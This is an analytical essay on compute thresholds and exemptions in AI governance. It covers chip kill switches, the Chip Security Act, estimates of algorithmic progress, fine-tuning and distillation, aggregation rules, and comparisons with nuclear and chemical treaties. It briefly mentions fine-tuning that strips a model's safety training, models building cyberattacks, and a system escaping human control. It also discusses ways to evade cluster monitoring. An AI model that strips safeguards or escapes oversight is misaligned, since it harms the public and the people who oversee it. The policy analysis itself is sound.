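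Under use-based regulation, a developer's obligations would depend on what she intended the model to do. The student is training a model for her thesis and nobody will rely on it, so she would probably be exempt. Businesses would find it harder to tell whether they were exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss a 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both, because the site's algorithm influences who sees the advertisement. Even this use-based bill relied on a size test to exempt small businesses.

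Use-based rules also come too late if a model could become dangerous during training. Like the American exemption for recommender systems, they are hard for outsiders to check.

### Who else could use the switch

The objection to remote control applies wherever the threshold is set. An exemption is a promise about how an authority will use its power to disable chips. Unless the chipmaker sells a separate model to small users, their chips contain the same disabling mechanism as everyone else's. An attacker who gained control of it, or a government that wanted to silence a university, would have no reason to honour the promise. Sastry and colleagues warn that someone could seize or misuse such a mechanism.

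In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote publicly that the company's chips do not have kill switches or backdoors and should not have them. He argued that such controls create single points of failure, and he compared them to the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device designed to give the US government access to private communications. Researchers found flaws in the Clipper chip, and the government abandoned the scheme.

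Nvidia has a commercial reason to say this, since foreign customers may avoid chips that Washington can turn off. But Ansari, an academic, raises a related concern about the proposed guarantee processor. Putting enforcement in one enclosed component makes it easier to protect physically but creates a single point of failure. An alternative design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. An attacker would have to defeat many of them, though each block is more exposed.

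The damage from an attack would depend on how the control works. If chips stop when they receive a signed command, someone who stole the signing key could stop a great many at once. If chips stop when their licences expire, the thief could instead issue unlimited licences, which would defeat the control but keep the chips running. To stop those chips, an attacker would have to disable the licensing office. If licences lasted a week and the office took a month to recover, chips without spare licences would be idle for about three weeks. A student's server would stop too, unless chips were guaranteed a minimum amount of computing.

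The political objection is that remote control gives whoever issues the licences leverage over everyone who needs them. If only the United States issued licences, a Brazilian hospital could lose the use of its chips in a trade dispute unrelated to AI safety. An exemption for small users in American law would only partly reassure the hospital, because Congress could repeal it and Brazilians can't vote in American elections.

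Buyers might switch to other suppliers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, describes how Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles in 1998. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts and advertised them as free of those rules. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

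The satellite case shows that buyers can leave a supplier whose products come with too many conditions. The Huawei figures are weaker evidence, because American export controls already limited what Chinese customers could buy. The figures don't show that a hospital in Brazil would choose a Huawei chip to avoid a location check, although it might choose one to avoid a kill switch.

### Right-to-compute laws

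Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, limits how the state government can restrict the private ownership and use of computing resources for lawful purposes. Any such restriction must be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This is close to the test American courts apply to laws that burden fundamental rights.

The Act would help a student in Montana if a state agency ordered her to turn off her chips, because the agency would have to justify the order. A restriction on all AI training would probably not be narrow enough. A small run might be easier to defend than a large one, since the state would struggle to show a compelling reason to stop the small one.

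But the Act sets no number of chips or FLOP below which the state can't interfere, and it protects a company's data centre on the same terms as a student's server. The state could restrict either if it had a sufficiently strong reason, and the state legislature can amend or repeal the Act.

Montana's law also can't override valid federal law, so it wouldn't stop Congress from creating a national licensing system for chips. It doesn't oblige Nvidia to keep a chip running or a cloud company to keep a customer. A guaranteed minimum of compute built into the hardware would protect the student against a missing licence but not against a police raid. Montana's law does roughly the reverse, so she would need both to be well protected.

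### The reply: narrow, shared and rule-bound control

Supporters of remote control can concede that a general-purpose kill switch controlled by one government would be dangerous. They would limit what the mechanism can do, divide control of it among several states, and make it follow published rules. The flexHEG proposals combine these ideas with an open design and a guaranteed minimum for small clusters.

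Dividing control among states involves a trade-off. If a chip accepts a licence from any one of several states, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, a developer who wants to escape the rules needs only one friendly state or one stolen key. If all the states must approve each licence, evasion becomes much harder, but any one of them can stop the chips by refusing. Requiring a majority would reduce both risks without eliminating either.

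The mechanism could also be limited to detecting violations, leaving punishment to people. Ansari argues that governance hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof, as long as inspectors can tell when someone has tampered with it. He compares this with the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards at nuclear sites. A government that found a broken seal could investigate, impose a fine or go to court. An attacker who took over a system that only detects violations could create false alarms or hide real violations, but couldn't turn off a hospital's chips.

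This answers much of the security objection, but it is slower. If a dangerous training run needed only another two days, a court order might come too late. People who expect such emergencies will still want a switch, which people who distrust governments more than they fear AI will still refuse. Limiting the switch to the few very large runs where minutes or days might matter can narrow the disagreement, and there is little reason to extend it to 16 chips.

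### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act would be a limited step towards hardware controls. Its main purpose is to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, and the Senate included a companion version in its annual defence bill, according to a law firm's advisory on Mondaq. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them.

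By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill with minimal changes, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

The committee's March 2026 text would require checks on where chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its main clauses, though she says she has no legal training. Within a year of the Act becoming law, exported chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether somebody has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical, and periodic audits at the buyer's site would count. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's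 Doubts* (2026) describes the strictest option as a signal from the chip that reveals its location.

None of those clauses requires a way to disable chips, but they let the Commerce Secretary require "enhanced" mechanisms later if an assessment identifies any the Secretary considers appropriate. The quoted wording doesn't expressly rule out disabling. The assessment is due within two years, and the Secretary then has up to two more years to impose a requirement. If the Act became law in December 2026, a dispute over whether "enhanced" mechanisms include disabling might not arise until 2030.

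The chip industry has opposed even the location checks. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, later said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the checks. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment.

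Nvidia has since moved further on tracking. Eastland reports that it will require customers outside the US that rent out AI chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the chips' location for US government audits. This is consistent with Reber's statement about kill switches, because software can report a chip's location without being able to stop the chip. It also shows that a chipmaker can impose monitoring through its sales terms before any law requires it.

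The Act's main requirement, as Rehman quotes it, does not exempt small orders. It applies to "any covered integrated circuit product" sent abroad, so a Brazilian university's 16 H100s would need a mechanism just as a data centre's 50,000 would. If the mechanism failed to confirm that nobody had diverted the university's chips, and a reasonable time for repairs had passed, the Bureau of Industry and Security would receive a report. The quoted clauses do not provide for automatic shutdown, so a student's training run could continue in the meantime.

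## Whether small computations stay low-risk

Every compute exemption rests on the factual claim that people can't do much harm with a small amount of computing power. This has held so far for general-purpose models trained from scratch with 10^22 FLOP. But training methods keep improving, so 10^22 FLOP produces a more capable model each year. And someone who starts from another developer's powerful model may need very little compute of her own.

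### How fast training methods improve

Researchers express progress in training methods as the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. This progress includes better data as well as better algorithms.

The best-known estimate, a factor of three, comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the large first stage of training, and assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date, which is clearly false. One of the researchers concedes in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that this assumption may have pushed the estimate well above or below the true rate. With updated data, the study's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

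Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and got a factor of about six. They combined scores on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that they could compare models that nobody had tested on the same questions. They then assumed that capability on this scale depends on training compute as follows:

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b reflects the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method. They had enough data for only three such families, all from Meta (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), which gave an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

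e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 5.9.

The answer depends heavily on k. The Llama 2 models alone give a factor of 4 and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain the difference. Their full range is 1 (no progress) to 50.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff drafted the treaty with the threshold of 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a simpler method. For each of several capability levels, it measures how quickly the least training compute any model had used to reach that level fell between 2023 and 2025. The median decline across levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average with subjective weights was about 60. Individual levels ranged from about 2 to about 30,000, so the median looks more reliable.

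These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. MIRI measured "catch-up", which is how little compute a later developer needs to match an existing result. A later developer can copy published methods and train on text that a stronger model wrote. Ho and colleagues excluded models that they knew had learned from other models in this way, to isolate the effect of each model's own training compute. The 2024 study also excluded everything developers do to a model after pre-training, where much recent progress has happened.

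Catch-up is the more relevant rate for an exemption, since the worry is that a small group will reproduce something dangerous. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an example of how fast it can be. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release, with roughly a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model spends more computation reasoning before it answers, which offsets some of the saving in training. Readers of the post also objected that recent developers train their models more deliberately for benchmarks, which would make progress look faster than it is.

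The researchers who estimate these rates are not confident of any particular number. The MIRI author's overall guess for catch-up is a factor of 20 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 200. Epoch AI puts the general rate at about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, and its author says his guess might change from day to day.

### What four years would do to a threshold

If the yearly factor is g, a run of C FLOP done t years from now achieves as much as a larger run would with today's methods:

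old-method equivalent = C × g^t

The table applies this to an exempt run of 10^22 FLOP.

| Years from now | Factor of 3 a year | Factor of 6 a year | Factor of 16 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^22 | 3.6 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 6.6 × 10^26 |

At a factor of three a year, the exempt run after four years would match one just below the level at which the draft treaty bans training. At a factor of six, it would match a run above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At 16, it would match a run larger than any completed when MIRI's staff drafted the treaty. In each case, the doctoral student could do the exempt run on her 16 H100s in under three weeks and would not need permission.

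An authority could try to hold capability constant by cutting the threshold each year. Threefold annual cuts would lower it to about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP after four years. One H100 running in 16-bit format at 40% utilisation would reach that limit in three and a half days. With sixfold annual cuts, the same chip would reach the limit in about five and a half hours, and with sixteenfold cuts, in under seven minutes. No authority could police a seven-minute limit, and an exemption that small would be worthless to anyone who trains models. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, reaches the same conclusion about a world in which one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

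### Why small runs may gain less than the formula suggests

The formula applies the same factor to small and large runs. Ho and colleagues made that assumption too, because they had too little data to test it, and there is some evidence that it is wrong.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares small language models trained with two designs, the LSTM, which was standard before 2017, and the Transformer, which most developers use now. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target for prediction error, and 29 times as much to reach a harder target that took more training. The Transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run.

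Most of the other improvements they tested helped small and large models about equally, but not by much. Together these reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10, whereas the 2024 study's estimate implies a reduction by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the larger runs of 2023, two changes accounted for 88% of the gains on a logarithmic scale: the switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute as runs get larger. Epoch AI's *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* similarly concludes that some advances help only at large scale.

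If this is right, much of the apparently steady progress in methods is a by-product of growth in the compute used for training, which rose about fourfold a year. Someone who stays at 10^22 FLOP doesn't get that benefit. For exempt runs, g could then be well below three, in which case the exemption would stay safe much longer than the table suggests.

I would be wrong to treat that as settled, though.

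The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the student's run is at least 10,000 times larger than any of them. Models that counted as small in the experiments are tiny by the standards of an exemption. Epoch AI's article describes the extrapolation to 2023 as heroic and notes that the experiments did not test better data, which the article's author suspects is the larger source of progress. Capabilities rose in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute. Better data, which small developers can also use, explains that more easily than a benefit that depends on scale.

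The rate could also rise if AI systems take over much of the research into training methods. Epoch AI's author thinks it would, but expects a shortage of compute to limit the increase.

### Capability from somebody else's training run

A count of the student's own FLOP leaves out the compute used to train any model she starts from. Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further on new examples, usually takes about 1% of the compute of the original run, according to Heim and Koessler. With an exemption of 10^22 FLOP, she could therefore fine-tune a model that took 10^24 FLOP to train. She might teach it to summarise court judgments, but somebody else could use the same technique to remove the safety training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

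A small model can also inherit capability through distillation, in which a developer trains it to imitate a large model's answers. This takes far less compute than learning the same things from raw text. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capability of the language model BERT and needed about 3% of the compute. A regulator who looked only at the small model's training run would miss the large model's training run, which made the small model possible.

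Distillation mostly passes on what a larger model can already do, so it helps small developers catch up with the best existing model but does little to take them past it. This matters for the last column of the table because MIRI's factor of 16 includes distilled models. Exempt runs could hardly follow that trend for four years unless someone kept training much larger models to distill. A treaty that stopped large training runs would therefore also slow the progress of small ones, though developers could still distill existing models.

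How soon a small developer can use a capability that others developed depends largely on how soon someone publishes the weights of a model that has it. The gap between the first model with a capability and the first open one can be short. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to OpenAI's o1 within months, with less training compute, and a writer for Epoch AI thinks distillation may have helped. Benchmarks can understate the gap if the later developer trained its model for the tests. Once weights are public, nobody can recall them. Barnett notes that the weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

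For general-purpose models, then, the decision to release a powerful model matters more than the small runs that follow. If the released model is already dangerous, stopping the student's fine-tuning does little good, because other people can use the original. If it is harmless until somebody modifies it, an exempt computation can make it dangerous. Barnett would classify such a model as catastrophically dangerous from the start and prevent anyone from training it, because he sees little hope of controlling every later modification.

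Narrow biological models may be dangerous even without inheriting capabilities from another model. A model that learns only from protein or gene sequences doesn't have to use compute to learn grammar, history or computer code, so it can become very good at its one task with little compute. The efficiency estimates come from language models, so they are no guide here. Someone would still need materials and laboratory skill to do harm with such a model's output, and controls on those may do more good than a lower FLOP threshold.

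### Running a model

Someone who already has a trained model can run it (called inference) without training anything. Disabling a chip remotely would stop both training and inference, but the thresholds in current law are about training. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none of their training thresholds cover inference. California's SB 53 also counts only training.

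This gap matters because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Longer reasoning can also make up for some training, as it did in OpenAI's o1. Ansari suggests, as an illustration, that a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might match one trained with 10^26 by reasoning for longer.

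Extending a FLOP threshold to cover running would produce odd results. At two operations per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters uses 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. If a hospital's model processes 200 million tokens a day, it uses

(2 × 10^8) × (1.4 × 10^11) = 2.8 × 10^19 FLOP per day,

and it passes 10^22 FLOP after about a year. The model is no more dangerous on that day than it was on the first.

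A limit on FLOP per second suits this kind of work better. It applies to whatever the chips are doing, so nobody has to distinguish training from running, and the hospital wouldn't exceed it just by operating for a long time. The executive order had a reporting rule of this type for very large clusters, but according to Ansari it applied only to those with networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. A speed limit also restricts how many copies of a model someone can run at once, which would matter if the copies were attacking computer networks or doing AI research.

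But a speed limit low enough to stop a dangerous model from running at all would exempt almost nothing. Sixteen H100s at 20% utilisation perform about 3.2 × 10^15 FLOP per second, enough to generate roughly 22,600 tokens per second with the hospital's model. At 50 tokens per second each, about 450 copies could run at once, and a criminal might need only one.

People disagree about how much the cost of running a model protects against misuse. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* mostly disregards this cost, and cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. One reader replied that cost matters for tasks at the edge of what models can do, where a user may need a lot of computation to succeed. If the reader is right, the most dangerous uses may at first require large clusters that an authority already monitors, and would become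 possible on exempt clusters later.

Barnett thinks running today's models should stay unrestricted because they are not catastrophically dangerous. If someone trained a model that was, he thinks governments would have to monitor even small clusters capable of running it, and that this might be prohibitively difficult. The risk of exempting the running of models therefore depends on the most dangerous model people can obtain. A legislature could narrow the exemption when a more dangerous model became available, but a guaranteed minimum built into the chips would still protect anyone running that model.

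### Whether it is enough for large developers to stay ahead

Aarne and Petrie defend a permanent baseline by arguing, as Pilz, Heim and Brown have, that organisations with far more compute will stay ahead and can prepare defences. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a scheme that keeps control of the moving frontier will probably be enough. It wouldn't need to keep any fixed level of capability out of reach of small users forever.

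Gundlach and colleagues' findings support the first part of this argument. If new methods save more compute on large runs than on small ones, the largest developers' lead will grow. Even if that lead lasts, small developers could eventually reach any given capability, so safety depends on how much time the lead provides.

The largest training runs of late 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 50,000 times the exempt amount. By the formula's rough estimate, a run of 10^22 FLOP would match their results after about ten years at a yearly factor of three, six years at a factor of six, and just under four years at 16. Governments and companies would have that long to learn what such models can do and to repair the systems those models threaten. They would have longer if small runs gain less than large ones.

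That head start may still be too short for the slowest defences. It also shrinks if somebody publishes the weights of a frontier model, because users then don't have to wait until they can train their own. And a head start does little against the danger that worries MIRI most, a system that escapes human control.

The draft treaty would itself shorten defenders' lead. It caps new training at 10^24 FLOP, only 100 times the exempt amount. Exempt runs would close that gap in about four years if training efficiency tripled each year, or in less than two years if it grew 16-fold each year. The treaty relies on its ban on research to slow this down. Defenders would keep some of their advantage because they could still use the more powerful models that existed before the treaty.

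### Evidence that would decide the question

A government could collect the most useful evidence cheaply. Its researchers could train one set of models from scratch with the best public methods, train another on the outputs of stronger models, and give both the same tests of dangerous abilities. At the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $7,000, so the government could pay for dozens every year. Such tests have limits, but the results would be much more relevant to an exemption than estimates from a handful of Llama models.

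If the models trained from scratch barely improved from year to year, the exemption for small training runs would look safe, and the case for cutting it would be weak. If only the second set improved quickly, the authority would have good reason to control access to the stronger models and leave small runs alone. Rapid improvement in both sets would support the precautionary view, especially if it included abilities such as designing pathogens or automating AI research.

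MIRI's post also includes a testable forecast. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The author predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match its benchmark score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% range from a tenth of that figure to ten times as much. Many outcomes in that range would fit both his view and a much slower trend, but a result near the bottom would be hard to reconcile with a factor of three.

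Testing the argument about staying ahead would require a different record, with four dates for each dangerous ability: when a frontier model first showed it, when an open model first did, when an exempt run could first produce it, and when the main defences were in use. Governing the frontier would look sufficient if defences were regularly in use before open models had the ability, but even a long lead for the largest developers would offer little reassurance if defences came years after.

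## How exempt amounts are added together

Anyone drafting an exemption for small computations has to decide which computations to add together before comparing the total with the limit. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues exempts training runs below 10^22 FLOP but doesn't limit how many a group may do. With 16 H100s in 8-bit format, the doctoral student's group could do 50 runs just under the limit in a year, about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, without asking permission.

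A group that trains 50 unrelated exempt models is probably doing no harm, because small models don't add up to a large one. It would matter more if every run continued training the same model. Similarly, training spread over many small sites could weaken a hardware exemption that treats each site separately. The aggregation rule, which decides which runs, chips or customers are counted together, can therefore matter as much as the threshold itself.

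The draft treaty has part of such a rule for training. Its definition of a training run includes a large search for good settings, in which developers train many trial versions, so they can't treat each trial as a separate exempt run. The definition doesn't specify whether two rounds of fine-tuning on the same model, a month apart, count as one run.

### Three servers in one building

Suppose the student's group adds a third eight-chip server to the two in its basement, bringing the total to 24 H100s. Under the draft treaty, the three servers are now a "covered chip cluster", which has to be in a declared and monitored facility. The draft gives three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. The group loses its exemption for all 24 chips, including the 16 it could previously use unmonitored.

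The draft adds chips together if they meet any one of three conditions:

- They are physically in the same place.
- The connections between separate machines have a combined capacity of more than 25 gigabits per second.
- They are networked to work on the same job.

The group's servers meet the location condition even if no cable connects them. Rule-makers have a good reason to include this condition, because an inspector can count the chips in a basement much more easily than find out what they computed last month. Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 25 gigabits per second because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users shouldn't exceed it.

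But the definition doesn't mention who owns the chips. If the physics, chemistry and biology departments each kept one server in the same science building, their 24 chips would form a covered cluster, even if none of the departments knew about the other two. Gaming cards could cause the same problem. A hall of residence with 100 cards, each a fifth as fast as an H100, would contain 20 H100-equivalents. The draft says its definition of AI chips may extend to hardware that people can effectively repurpose for AI, so it isn't clear that the hall would be exempt. Requiring common ownership or control as well as a shared location would solve this, though inspectors would then have to investigate who owns or controls the chips.

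Speed is not the only thing the draft counts. A set of chips is also over the limit if its accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to AI chips, exceeds that of 16 H100s:

16 × 80 GB = 1,280 GB.

Memory determines how large a model the chips can hold. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 640 billion parameters would fill 1,280 GB. Scher and colleagues include the test to make it harder to train models illicitly across several small clusters.

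The test makes a big difference for some chips. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has 141 GB of memory, so nine H200s stay under the memory limit and ten exceed it. A buyer who knew only the rule about 16 H100-equivalents could easily get this wrong. It also takes fewer of the newer chips to reach the speed limit. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at about 36,000 TPP, so one eight-chip server has about 288,000, compared with 253,184 for 16 H100s. It will therefore not remain safe to assume that a single server is a small holding.

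The draft also counts broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body has certified their destruction. A group with 16 working H100s and two broken ones would count as having 18.

### The same servers in three laboratories

Now suppose the three servers are in laboratories in different towns and are not connected to each other. Each laboratory has eight H100s, which is half the limit, so nobody needs to monitor the servers.

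How the servers got there also matters. The draft forbids breaking up a covered cluster or rotating small stockpiles among sites to escape monitoring. Three universities that had each bought one server would be exempt. The student's university would not be exempt if it moved its 24 chips out of the basement to avoid the rules, even though the result would look identical. An inspector would need purchase and transport records to tell the two cases apart.

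The definition needs some rewording. It covers "any set of AI chips or networked cluster" above the limit, which, read literally, includes any chips anywhere, even if they aren't connected. Scher and colleagues evidently don't mean this, because another article lets small unconnected holdings stay unmonitored. But a laboratory that could lose its chips would want the definition itself to make this clear.

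The American export rule of November 2026 uses a looser test of connection, with no minimum connection speed. It adds together "linked data centers", which Holland & Knight describe as separate sites connected physically or digitally to operate as a single pooled resource. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data as the signs of such a pool.

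The three laboratories' 24 H100s come to about 3% of the export rule's 12,000,000 TPP line, so the rule wouldn't affect them. But its test would sometimes group them differently from the treaty's. For example, the laboratories might be connected at 10 gigabits per second, with one scheduling program that sends each student's job to a single free server. They would probably still be three small holdings under the treaty's definition, because the connection is slow and chips in different servers never work on the same job, but they look like one pool under the export rule's test, because they balance workloads.

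The functional test depends on what the owners do, and it won't become obsolete when internet connections get faster. The speed test would be much easier for a small laboratory to apply, because the laboratory can read the speed off its equipment and doesn't need a lawyer to decide whether a shared scheduler makes it part of "a unified whole". Some vagueness may be tolerable in a duty to apply for a licence, but if an authority can disable the chips, the laboratory needs to know beforehand whether it is exempt.

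### Adding by customer and by model

The export rule counts only the computing power used by companies from listed countries, so a data centre with 50,000 H100s can be below the threshold if those companies rent 500 of them. WilmerHale refers to the access that "companies" receive, whereas Katten describes the threshold in terms of a single company and advises data centres to track computing power for each customer group. The difference matters if two unrelated Chinese companies each rent 400 H100s from the same data centre. Each is well below the threshold, but together they use about 12.7 million TPP, which is over it. WilmerHale's wording seems closer to the rule, and a cautious data centre would add the two together. It could then need a licence to serve one company because of another customer that the company had never heard of.

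BIS expects exporters to obtain evidence that the data centre has checked who owns and controls its customers, partly so that companies can't avoid the rule "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs", as quoted in the National Law Review. The count also includes computing power that a customer from an unlisted country uses to train models for a company from a listed one, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026).

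Cloud providers could use their billing records to apply a similar method to small users. But if the student's group rented eight H100s from each of three providers, each provider would see only eight. To count all 24, someone would have to combine the records, and would then know a lot about everybody's research. University accounts would also be hard to handle. If 40 students each ran a small job on one account, their combined total could exceed a limit that no single job would reach. Separate accounts would avoid this, but the provider might then miss a single project that used several of them.

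The period over which a rule adds up amounts also matters. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule gave each recipient a yearly allowance and, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), allowed any number of shipments within it. Splitting an order into smaller ones therefore gained the buyer nothing. But the allowance ran by calendar year, so a buyer could have received one year's worth in December and another in January. A rolling 12-month total would have closed that gap but required more bookkeeping.

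European law instead adds up training compute for each model. The AI Act's threshold refers to cumulative training compute, which, according to a recital to the Act, includes pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning before release. If the three laboratories each used 4 × 10^21 FLOP on one stage of training the same model, the total would be 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, wherever the servers were. If they trained three different models, each model's total would be 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

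Adding up the compute used to train a model fits the purpose of a training threshold better than counting chips does, because the trained model is what might be dangerous. The total is harder to define when one group improves another's model. As a rough guide, the European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. A student who fine-tunes a large open model with a small amount of compute therefore doesn't inherit responsibility for the original run. That is sensible for paperwork, but it means that the provider's duties don't correspond to how capable the resulting model is.

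| Rule | What it adds together | Three servers in one building | Three unconnected laboratories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty's hardware limit | chips in one place, with fast links or working jointly | 24 H100s, so monitored | 8 H100s each, so exempt unless someone split a covered cluster |
| Export rule's test | computing power for companies from listed countries, at one centre or a linked pool | one total, far below the line | three totals, further below it |
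| EU training threshold | training that goes into one model | one total per model | the same total per model |
| Cloud records | chip-hours bought by one customer | one total if one customer rents all three | one total only if somebody combines the customer's records |

### Two treaties that exempt small quantities

Nuclear and chemical inspectors already face this problem, and their treaties deal with it in different ways. The model agreement for nuclear safeguards, INFCIRC/153, sets out how the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states without nuclear weapons aren't diverting material to make them. Paragraph 37 lets a state ask the agency to exempt small amounts of material. The total exempted across the country may not exceed one kilogram of "special fissionable material" (plutonium and enriched uranium) at any time, with separate limits of 10 tonnes for natural uranium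 and 20 tonnes for thorium.

The agreement doesn't count every kilogram of uranium equally. If uranium is enriched to 20% or more, the state multiplies its weight by its enrichment, so a kilogram at 90% counts as 0.9 kilograms. Below 20%, the state multiplies the weight by five times the square of the enrichment. Ten kilograms at 4% therefore count as

10 × 5 × 0.04² = 0.08 kilograms.

H100-equivalents similarly convert different chips into one unit. The uranium formula also gives much less weight to material that is harder to turn into a bomb. A similar formula for chips might give less weight to those with little memory or slow connections, instead of applying a separate memory test with a hard limit.

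Under the nuclear rule, splitting material among laboratories does not change the total. If three laboratories in one country each wanted to hold 400 grams of exempt plutonium, the combined amount would exceed the state's ceiling, and the state could not exempt all of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention counts by laboratory instead. A laboratory may make less than 100 grams a year in total of the chemicals on the Convention's strictest list, for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes, without declaring itself or accepting routine inspection. Three laboratories that each made 90 grams would all be exempt, even though their combined 270 grams would be over the limit for a single laboratory. The Convention also bars each state from holding more than one tonne of these chemicals in total for permitted purposes.

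A national ceiling on exempt chips would give a treaty body some protection against many small sites adding up to a large total. A thousand laboratories with 16 H100s each would have 16,000 in total, and the draft treaty would exempt them all. But if the ceiling were 1,000 H100-equivalents, 62 such laboratories would almost use it up, and the next would get no exemption, however harmless its work. The government would have to ration exemptions, perhaps through a queue or a lottery, or by favouring laboratories it liked. Giving every state the same ceiling would also allow Luxembourg far more exempt chips for its size than India.

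The case for a national ceiling is weaker for chips than for plutonium. Exempt plutonium from several laboratories can go into one weapon, whereas chips in several laboratories threaten the draft treaty's aims only if they work on something together, or if each laboratory's chips are dangerous alone. Chips also do new work every day, so a ceiling on how many a country holds doesn't limit how much computation they do over ten years. A yearly limit like the one for chemicals would require somebody to measure use. Once a single laboratory has trained a dangerous model, people can copy it without any more exempt chips.

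The chemical approach therefore suits small users better, because a laboratory can check whether it is exempt without knowing what every other laboratory in the country is doing. A national ceiling could still be useful as a warning, although somebody would have to know the exempt total. If that total grew unexpectedly, the authority could look for common ownership or joint work before withdrawing any exemptions.

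### Finding sites that nobody has declared

An authority can't check whether three servers are connected if it doesn't know they exist. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that as compute thresholds fell, finding undeclared sites would become infeasible before tracking new chips or controlling known facilities would.

By one estimate, satellites can reliably detect data centres only above about 10 megawatts of power, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large data centres need unusual cooling equipment, but a small one looks much like any other commercial building from above. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because a site with 100 H100-equivalents draws about 100 kilowatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts.

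The satellite figure is based on a single public study. Its software recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample and missed all four below that size, but four is a small sample for setting a threshold. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the study doesn't establish the smallest detectable site, and that intelligence agencies may do better than public researchers. Scher and colleagues similarly guess that sites with 10,000 chips should be relatively easy to find, that 1,000 is unclear, and that sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Even if the satellite figure is ten times too high, 1,000 H100-equivalents is still more than 60 times the draft treaty's limit.

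Ownership records can account for more chips than satellites can. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. Knowing the owner doesn't reveal which building the chips are in, and the owners of the other 4.5 million are less certain. But if an authority tracked every new chip from the factory, it would need to search only for those already in circulation when the rules began, and those would gradually wear out.

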